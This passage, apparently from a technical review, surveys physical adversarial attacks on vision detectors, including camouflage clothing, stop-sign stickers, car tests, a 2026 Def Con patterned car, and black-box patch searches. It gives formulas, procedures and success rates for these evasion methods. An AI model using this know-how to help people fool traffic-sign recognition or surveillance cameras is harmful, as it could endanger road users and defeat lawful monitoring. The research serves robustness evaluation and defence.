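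In the second stage they freeze the generator and look for the best input. Optimising an input large enough for a bolt of cloth would be difficult, so they optimise a small block of 4 by 4 positions and repeat it. During the optimisation they cut out larger windows that wrap around the block's edges, as if its top were joined to its bottom and its left side to its right, so the pattern also has to work across the joins. Random squares from the finished texture gave an AP of 36.2, almost as low as with the old patch seen whole. The AP was 47.0 without the second stage, and 66.4 when they optimised a repeating block of pixels directly, with no generator.

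A tailor then made the printed polyester into clothes. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, indoors and outdoors. Hu and colleagues calculated the success rate at nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. A dress scored 89%, a T-shirt 77% and a skirt 29%, compared with 9% for clothes in random colours. YOLOv2 almost always missed the wearer from directly in front or behind. The effect was weaker from the side, where less cloth faces the camera. Versions made for Faster R-CNN reached 93%. Those made for YOLOv3 reached 70%, but only after the researchers halved the size of the input images.

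The wearer can turn around but has to dress in the pattern, because a small garment like the skirt shows too little of it. Distance still weakened the effect. The group judged transfer to other detectors to be not very good, and methods built specifically for transfer, such as T-SEA, came later.

### Patches that look natural

All these patterns are garish, and a guard might be suspicious of one. In 2017, Brown and colleagues had already disguised the toaster patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye design with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Later researchers used generative models, which are networks that produce realistic pictures.

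*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), whose method goes by the name GNAP, starts from BigGAN or StyleGAN, two generators already trained on real photographs. The attacker leaves the generator $G$ unchanged and never edits a pixel directly. The search is over the generator's input $z$, which in simplified form means solving

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\mathrm{obj}}\big(A(G(z),x,t)\big)\big]$$

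The gradient passes through the detector and the pasting step, as in the original attack, and then through the generator. Every candidate patch is a picture the generator can produce, such as a dog, so it looks more or less natural. This leaves far fewer patterns to choose from, because most pixel arrangements that would fool the detector do not look like a photograph of anything. In independent surveys, people found the patches significantly more natural than earlier ones.

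*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaced the generator with a *diffusion model*, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Its method, DM-NAP, was meant to avoid mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) searched in the compressed representation that some diffusion models use instead of pixels.

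The papers describe the strength of these attacks as "competitive" or, in the case of DM-NAP, only "acceptable". But in 2025 Zheng and colleagues tested the different families of patch on one benchmark, with no defence in place, and found large differences. The detectors' AP@0.5 on people fell to 33.9 with the original patch from Thys and colleagues and to 44.4 with the TC-EGA texture, but only to 71.2 with DM-NAP and 73.5 with GNAP. Making a patch look natural therefore removes most of its effect against an undefended detector, so it makes sense mainly where a person or a defence is also looking for patches.

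## Altered traffic signs, from the laboratory to commercial cars

Researchers attacked traffic sign recognition before they attacked person detection, and they have since tested the sign attacks on production cars. One attack, RP2 ("robust physical perturbations"), began in 2017 as a set of stickers on a stop sign. By 2024, other researchers had tried a version of it on four car models, and it mostly failed.

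### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced RP2 in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted stickers that a passer-by would take for graffiti but that would make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit. With white-box access to the classifier, they solved

$$\arg\min_\delta\ \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

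Here $\delta$ is the change to the sign, and the mask $M_x$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small. NPS is a printability penalty like the one Thys and colleagues later used. The last term is the loss $J$ between the classifier's output $f_\theta$ and the label $y^*$ the attacker wants, averaged over many images $x_i$ of the sign. The function $T_i$ fits the stickers to each image, for example by rotating them when the sign is rotated. The averaging is a form of expectation over transformations, but much of the variation comes from real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulated views alone would miss some physical effects.

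To position the mask, they first let the change cover the whole sign and penalised its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This penalty tends to concentrate the change in a few areas, which showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then drew graffiti-like shapes over those areas and optimised the change again within the shapes.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and up to 60 degrees off-centre. With abstract black and white stickers on the sign, a classifier of US signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. Stickers spelling "love" and "hate" worked in 10, and all five failures were at about three metres or closer. The margin was sometimes small. In one photograph with the abstract stickers, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 39% and "Stop" 30%. For the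 road test, they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. A set made for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 87.5%.

In all these tests, however, a person cropped the sign out of each image by hand before the classifier received it, a step that a car has to do automatically. When the researchers used partly random crops instead, the attack's laboratory success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the US classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other classifier.

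### The objection from distance and angle

In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks should not matter to a moving car. A camera has a fixed resolution, so a pattern that misleads a detector at one distance loses detail or changes scale at another. An approaching car films the sign from many distances and angles, so a simple majority vote over recent frames should give the right answer.

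Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three existing attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an early form of PGD. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. However, the coarser one-step patterns made against a sign classifier worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. They also drove towards altered signs in a car running YOLO. In one drive, YOLO reported a sports ball for two frames, but otherwise its results for the altered signs were much like those for unaltered prints.

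This was good evidence against the attacks of the time, but none of them used a pattern optimised over many views. The loss was also poor, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged, because it targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign as well. They left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues next tested RP2, which did optimise over many views. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the attack's success against a classifier to cropping. Cropping a sign and resizing it to the classifier's 32 by 32 pixels makes near and distant signs look much the same. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within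 them, and the detector also uses the surroundings. They concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

### Two attacks on detectors

Both sides published evidence within two months. Eykholt's group reported preliminary results on YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four objectors, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), but needed large changes to do so.

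*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), then presented the full version of RP2 for detectors. The attack's loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLOv2's 1,805 candidate boxes. Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also replaced the norm with a smoothness penalty, because the norm had produced pixelated patterns that lost their effect at a distance. They filmed a real stop sign from up to nine metres away, with either a full-size printed poster or two rectangular stickers on it. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

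| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

These figures may overstate the attack's success, because they include any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too. The Faster R-CNN in the test had a default confidence threshold of 80%, which makes such misses more likely.

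Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly in *ShapeShifter*. The loss averages over all $k$ region proposals, since the attack has to work on every one that covers the sign:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_i\big(M_t(x,\tanh x'),\,y'\big)\Big]+c\,\|\tanh x'-x_o\|_2^2$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel within the valid range, $M_t$ pastes the sign into a background $x$ after a random transformation $t$, and $L_i$ measures how far the label for proposal $i$ is from the attacker's chosen label $y'$. The last term keeps the result close to the real sign $x_o$. Faster R-CNN discards many proposals in a step that has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the proposal network first in each round and treated the surviving proposals as fixed. They changed only the red part of the sign, which left the white lettering readable.

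In the road test, each altered sign stood beside a real one in a car park while a car drove towards them from about 60 metres away. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It classified an altered sign designed to be mistaken for a person as a person in 190 of 405 frames and as a stop sign in one, and missed it in the other 214. It never detected two other altered signs as stop signs, in videos of 445 and 367 frames.

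That answers the objections about distance and angle and about majority votes for an attacker who has the detector. Without it, the attack was much weaker. Two signs had never registered as stop signs on the road, but seven other detectors recognised one of them in at least 12 of 15 indoor photographs. Both groups had also run a public detector on recorded video, and Eykholt and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether the attack would defeat a car's whole control system.

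### Three attacks on four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs. Later tests also tended to involve a single car model. To find out how general such successes were, Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from leading brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but all four are among five listed models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

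Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the detector version of RP2; SIB, by Zhao and colleagues; and FTE, which Jia and colleagues published in 2022. No code was available, so they rebuilt all three. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published white-box success rates, and their SIB did better than the original. Since a car's software is closed, they built each sticker pattern on a public *surrogate* detector, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attack transferring to the car.

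The tests were run on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. Earlier work had mostly counted video frames. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, divided the number of frames in which the attack worked by the total. Wang and colleagues instead watched the car's display and counted an attack as successful if the right sign was missing when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to appear on the display before the car passes it, whereas these cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign.

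The team tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogate models and five pairings of car and sign, running each three times. The attack succeeded in all three runs for two combinations and in none for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original publications. Both successes were against Car 2's stop sign recognition, one with RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB built on YOLOv5. Each of these attacks failed when built on the other surrogate. The third attack, FTE, failed in every run despite having the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%.

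The published rates therefore overstated the success of some attacks and understated that of others. RP2's rate for stickers outdoors was 18.9% (see the table above), yet the attack succeeded against Car 2 in all three runs. Three runs are a small sample, but they show that a low average success rate can hide the complete failure of one product.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues found that the way the cars store signs is one likely reason for the failures. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every trial. They cleared it only after passing its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

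Against a car that remembers a sign after one short detection, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If a hiding attack fails completely over the first half of the approach and works perfectly over the second, its average success rate over frames is 50%, but the car displays the sign every time, whereas an appearing attack with the same average always succeeds.

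To estimate these effects without a car, Wang and colleagues proposed two formulas:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{m/n},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{m/n},\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

SysHA and SysAA are the predicted success rates of hiding and appearing attacks, respectively, on the whole system. The researchers divide the approach into $n$ distance ranges and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds, $f^i$, in each. The car first detects a normal sign at distance $d$, travels at speed $v$, and needs time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $m$ chances to store one.

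Suppose a car detects signs from 30 metres away and needs one second to store each one. At 30 mph, it has about 2.2 chances to store a sign before passing it. A hiding attack that works on 90% of frames at every distance then has a predicted success rate of 79%. At 5 mph, the car has 13.4 chances and the predicted rate falls to 24%. The same drop in speed raises the predicted success rate of an appearing attack that works on 10% of frames from 21% to 76%. By this formula, hiding attacks were considerably less likely to succeed in the slow rooftop test than they would be in normal driving.

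Wang and colleagues then tested printed versions of the three attacks outdoors against public detectors and applied the formula at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The transfer columns show averages over six detectors, and all figures are percentages.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
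| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2 fooled its own target in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that gap is enough to make the attack fail. SIB's appearing version did worse than its hiding version when Wang and colleagues counted frames. Under the new formulas, the appearing version did better, with 87.6% against 45.1% in the white-box test and 64.2% against 12.4% in transfer.

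The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough to store a sign, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For RP2's white-box results at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is one second and 2% if it is half a second. The formula also treats each chance as independent, although the same sign in the same light will tend to fool a detector repeatedly or not at all. The all-or-nothing results on the real cars are more consistent with that tendency than with independence.

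Memory cannot explain every failure either. All six attack combinations also failed on Car 1, even though it no longer retained the sign when the team checked after 20 seconds. Poor transfer is the more likely cause of those failures.

Because the car stores signs it has detected, a defence against a hiding attack needs to restore the sign only long enough for the car to store it. An appearing attack is harder to defend against because the defence has to hold for the whole approach, and one that works on most frames could still let the false sign through.

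### Fake signs on later cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack on two more commercial cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as a sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for the real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario and cleared its memory between runs. The displays showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

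That result is consistent with the 6.67% for hiding attacks. Memory favours appearing attacks, which can need just one detection to reach the display, and DiffSign also transferred much better between public detectors than older methods. But a sign on the display does not necessarily change how a car drives. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, with ten runs per attack. DiffSign made the simulated car stop every time, while SIB and two versions of another attack never did. The car recognised SIB's fake sign only at short range, too late to affect whether it stopped.

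Other recent studies differ in how much of the driving system they test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests altered signs printed on A4 paper against sign classifiers, much as researchers did in 2017. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests an attack on the whole driving system in the CARLA simulator. The attackers are pedestrians wearing T-shirts that show a red camellia with a stop-sign pattern concealed in it, and the attack works only when several of them walk together in coordination.

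## The patterned car of 2026: attacks without access to the model

On 7 August 2026, a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern drove past a Flock camera at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read licence plates, and the company says they can also identify a vehicle by features such as its make, colour, damage or roof rack. A driver normally can't access the model inside a roadside camera, and so can't compute its gradients as Thys and colleagues did with YOLOv2. The driver must instead use a black-box attack, which either queries a model for its scores or relies on transfer.

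### What the Def Con test showed

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, made the pattern for his project noRecognition and worked with the video company Donut Media to wrap the car. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising the car while leaving it visible in the footage. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

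In the public part of the test, a patterned car drove past a camera. The claim that the software failed to register it rests on Swearingen's account. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Even with the video, one pass can't establish a success rate or show whether a plain wrap would have had the same effect. Flock's own log of several passes, with the car both wrapped and unwrapped, would be better evidence.

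Swearingen's larger numbers come from 31.7 million tests, all digital according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). He said that his system had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source models he tried. The hamradio.my blog post *DarkCogswell* (2026) lists those models: five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. None specialises in vehicles or licence plates, though general detectors such as YOLOv5 usually have a class for cars. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) had described the project as testing clothing patterns. The published results therefore concern people in patterned clothes and are only weak evidence of how a patterned car would perform.

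A "defeated" model can also still detect the wearer in some tests. One person detector, which Swearingen's team took from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, missed the wearer in 148 of 240 digital tests, or 61.7%. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 90%. The project compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body, but hamradio.my gives no score for the black garment in these tests. No single pattern beat all 11 models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had solved the problem of beating any single model and was still looking for one pattern that works across many.

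He is also selling clothes, and his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that such products are mostly "security theater" and argues that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing.

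*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a second demonstration that month, in which the artist Simon Weckert handed a reporter a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes in front of a camera running YOLO. The box labelled "PERSON" vanished whenever the reporter held up the shirt and returned when he took it away. The result is easier to check than the Yaris test, but Weckert used his own camera and the model he had designed the shirt to fool. He made the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin, but said he couldn't claim that it worked on them because the police won't say which model they use. He plans to make a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

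### Searching with scores alone

Weckert started with a random pattern, checked YOLO's confidence that a person was present, changed the colours or rotated a part, and checked again. An attacker can do this with any model that returns a score. Swearingen's system automates the search with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A generator produces a pattern, the detectors score it, and the generator becomes more likely to produce patterns like those that did well.

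The generator can improve without any gradient from the detectors. Suppose that a generator with weights $\phi$ produces pattern $p$ with probability $\pi_\phi(p)$, and that the reward $R(p)$ is higher when the detectors do worse. Then

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}[R(p)]=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(p)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(p)\big]$$

The only gradient on the right-hand side is that of the attacker's own generator, and the detectors contribute only the number $R(p)$. hamradio.my reports that Swearingen uses a standard algorithm of this type, PPO, alongside ordinary gradient attacks on models whose weights he has.

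*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) apply the same identity directly to the pixels. The generator is now just the current patch $\theta$ plus random noise $\sigma\epsilon$, where each entry of $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. For that generator, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $\epsilon/\sigma$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[r(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[r(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

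where $r$ is the reward. The attacker tries several noisy copies of the patch and moves towards those that worked best.

In an invented example, a patch has two pixels, both at 0.50, and the detector scores the object at 0.90 without the patch. The attacker tries four copies of the patch with $\sigma=0.1$, and the reward for each copy is the drop in the detector's score from 0.90.

| Noise $\epsilon$ | Pixels tried | Detector's score | Reward | Standardised reward |
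|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (0.40, 0.55) | 0.85 | 0.05 | −1.57 |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| (−0.5, −1) | (0.45, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.14 |

The last column is each reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Multiplying each noise vector by its standardised reward and averaging gives (0.71, −0.32), so the first pixel should get lighter and the second darker. The scores in this example come from a formula in which the true direction is (0.4, −0.2), so the estimate from four queries has nearly the right ratio between the two pixels. A real patch has thousands of pixel values, so the estimate is much noisier and the search takes many rounds.

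Gradient masking doesn't stop this kind of search, because the attacker doesn't use the model's gradients. A defence would have to make the scores uninformative or limit how many an attacker can collect.

### PatchBandit

PatchBandit, an attack from MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses NES to optimise the patch's pixels and also searches for its position and size. The attacker sees only the detector's boxes, labels and scores, and aims to suppress the class with the highest confidence score in the original image.

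1. Divide the image into a grid of possible positions. Describe each with four numbers, which cover its closeness to and overlap with the nearest real object, how much the texture varies there, and whether it touches the edge.
2. Choose a position by *Thompson sampling*, explained below.
3. Test several noisy copies of the patch there and update its pixels with NES.
4. Use the best reward from this round to improve the predictions for every position.
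5. If the reward has stopped improving for a set number of rounds, enlarge the patch and continue.

Thompson sampling favours positions that have worked but still tries those the attacker knows little about. PatchBandit predicts the reward at position $\ell$ as a weighted sum $\langle w,\varphi(\ell)\rangle$ of its four numbers $\varphi(\ell)$. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. In each round it draws one set of weights at random and picks the position with the highest predicted reward under those weights. Suppose one position has an expected reward of 0.20 with little uncertainty and another has 0.15 with a lot. A draw may put them at 0.21 and 0.28, and the attack then tries the second. If the reward there is low, later draws will rarely favour that position.

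An attack counts as a success only if the score of the original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below, measured on the image without random transformations. This includes both attacks that hide the object and attacks that make the detector report it as something else. In one example, a patch changed the detection from a boat with a score of 0.91 to a cat with a score of 0.92.

The table compares PatchBandit with patches of a fixed size. All figures are percentages, and YOLOS is a transformer-based detector.

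| Detector | PatchBandit, success | PatchBandit, median share of image | Fixed patch, 14.8% of image | Fixed patch, 3.7% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5 | 8.3 | 71.1 | 48.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7 | 0.9 | 79.6 | 66.2 |
| YOLOS | 59.1 | 8.3 | 55.4 | 36.0 |

Letting the patch grow produced more successes than using the large fixed patch, and the median patch area was smaller. The learned choice of position contributed less. On YOLOv5, a version without the four descriptive numbers did slightly better, at 78.9%. Some successes may come simply from the patch covering the object, since the search favours positions on or near it.

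MohajerAnsari and colleagues give PatchBandit's median number of queries on YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one table and 49 in another, and on Faster R-CNN as 177 and 8. Each larger number is one more than 22 times the smaller, so the smaller numbers probably count rounds of 22 queries, with one extra query for the original image. With 1,079 queries, PatchBandit needs about a hundred times fewer than an earlier black-box attack that used about 110,000, not over a thousand times fewer as the paper claims. The earlier attack also produced one patch for use on many images, whereas PatchBandit starts again for each image.

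That makes PatchBandit a poor fit for a moving car, which looks different in every frame. The researchers printed one patch and photographed it on bottles from about half a metre away. YOLOv5 classified the original bottle as a chair from the front and as a television from a tilted angle. On two other bottles, it still detected a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. Neither of these two results would count as a success under the rule for digital images.

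A driver passing a police camera can't see its scores, so the search for a pattern has to run on a substitute model.

### Making a patch transfer

Attackers try to improve transfer by varying the detector during optimisation, much as expectation over transformations varies the view. *T-SEA* (2023), short for "transfer-based self-ensemble attack", does this with a single detector. It randomly alters the training images, the detector's internal layers and the patch, so the pattern can't depend too closely on any one version of the model.

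AdvAD, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, introduced in April, uses two different detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The attacker has the weights of both and minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_p\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(\tilde x,p)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a randomly altered training image, $L_m$ is the attack's loss on detector $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is that detector's weight. The loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification term and adds a smoothness penalty. AdvAD also blanks out a random square of the patch during training, which spreads the effect over the whole pattern.

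During training, AdvAD moves each weight $\alpha_m$ against its own gradient, which for this sum is $L_m$, and then rescales the weights. If the losses are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are both 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the new weights are 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.478 and 0.522 after rescaling. The detector that the patch fools less therefore loses influence. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, concentrated on the harder detector when making their T-shirt. Zhu and colleagues argue that their rule keeps one model with a large loss from dominating, but removing it raised the detectors' mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

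They tested the patches on COCO photographs, with a plain white patch as a control. The table gives mAP, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an older method. Its patch and T-SEA's were both made on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| T-SEA | 28.2 | 34.4 | 40.1 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

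For AdvAD, only the SSD column measures transfer, because the patch was trained on the other two detectors. AdvAD beat AdvPatch there by 5.4 points, a modest gain. When Zhu and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 and SSD instead, the patch left Faster R-CNN at 33.9, no better than AdvPatch trained on one detector. They didn't test a transformer-based detector, the type to which current attacks transfer worst. They say the printed patches had high success rates but give only pictures, not numbers.

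An attacker who can buy the target camera may be able to avoid relying on transfer. Swearingen's detector, which came from camera firmware, is an example, since having the weights makes a white-box attack possible. The attacker still has to print the pattern and make it work when seen through a real lens.

### From the screen to the street

Two studies from 2026 tested adversarial patterns on full-size cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. They had access to its weights and used much the same loss as Thys and colleagues. They placed one patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the car's roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car.

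They filmed a side street from about 40 metres up. The table shows how much of the car's original objectness score remained on average, and the mAP in the digital test, which was 56.2 without a patch. The results for printed patches are for two parked cars in sunlight.

| Patch | Score left, digital | mAP, digital | Score left, printed, first car | Score left, printed, second car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
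| On the roof | 27% | 6.0 | 25% | 29% |
| Around the car | 14% | 7.5 | 43% | 75% |

The roof patch was about as strong in print as on screen, but the strips lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so they depend on exact placement and a clear view of the ground. A roof patch stays in the same place on the car. It still wasn't reliable everywhere. In a car park filmed by drone from 60 metres, it reduced the score to between 21% and 75% of its original value, depending on the car and the light.

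The strips were the better digital attack only when measured by objectness. By mAP, the roof patch was already slightly ahead. The study also concludes that simulating rain, fog and snow during training doesn't help, but this too depends on the measure. Patches trained with simulated weather reduced objectness less but gave a lower mAP in every digital comparison.

The closest parallel to the Yaris is a Peugeot 307 that Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered in a patterned matte film in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* They took the pattern from an earlier attack on YOLOv3 that was designed for a different car. They fitted it to the Peugeot panel by panel, blended the seams, and used an image-sharpening network to enlarge it from the 1:24 scale of a model car. They then took 394 pictures of the car, with and without the film, from all sides, at two distances and from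 a rooftop. The table shows the percentage of cars that each detector missed.

| Detector | Without the film | With the film |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| RT-DETR (transformer-based) | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| SSD | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 10.4 |

The most vulnerable detector still found the car in 83% of the pictures. Two detectors missed it less often with the film on, which can't be an effect of the attack working and gives an idea of how much the results vary for other reasons. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so the light and camera positions differed. The pattern had looked far stronger in simulation, where it raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.8% to 59.5% and RT-DETR's from 13.1% to 63.3%. It lost some of that effect because it was moved to another car, so comparing the simulated and real results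 doesn't isolate the effect of printing.

The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered, and Di and colleagues think that these and the car's outline often let detectors recognise it. Swearingen had the same problem with the Yaris's wheels. In pictures taken from a drone, the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are out of sight. Detectors labelled the Peugeot a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone from this angle, but the researchers took only 26 drone pictures and report no miss rate. In the evening, YOLOv5 missed just 7.6% of the patterned cars, probably because the camera captured less of the fine texture.

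Swearingen's result could still be right, since he optimised against more models and his pattern may be better. But a wrap that hides a car from a detector it wasn't made for, at street level and with the wheels showing, would be a much stronger attack than the one on the Peugeot, and a single pass is weak evidence for it. RAND, a US research organisation, is similarly sceptical about military uses. It concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge about the target and there are often cheaper ways to hide something. Combining several types of sensor, image resolutions and sampling rates would reduce the risk further, since one pattern would have to work on all of them.

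## CleverHans and ART: how a toolkit runs an attack and scores a model

CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are free Python libraries that give researchers a common set of attacks. Two groups that run the same attack on the same detector can get different scores, as happened with the patch from Thys and colleagues. When an attack's code isn't available, as with the traffic sign attacks, researchers have to write their own. A mistake in that code usually weakens the attack, and a weak attack makes any model look robust.

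### CleverHans

The CleverHans code repository dates from September 2016. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's social cues, and couldn't answer when it didn't see their faces. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* explains that the developers saw a parallel with models that score well on familiar test data without understanding the task.

Papernot and colleagues' report on CleverHans 2.1.0 says the library is meant to make robustness results comparable. When a model keeps a high accuracy under attack, either the model is robust or the attack is badly implemented, and readers can't tell which from the accuracy alone. If one group reports 60% under its own version of PGD and another reports 40% under a different version, the model with the higher score may be the less robust one. If both groups use the same code, settings and data, the difference comes from the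 models.

The CleverHans paper also says that a high score with the library assures researchers that the model is robust, which is too strong. Shared code makes scores comparable, but a defence that masks its gradients will defeat a shared gradient attack, so everyone who runs the attack will get the same inflated score.

Version 2.1.0 has eleven attacks. Several of them, including FGSM and PGD, follow the gradient of the loss within a fixed limit on the change. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that works:

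$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta)$$

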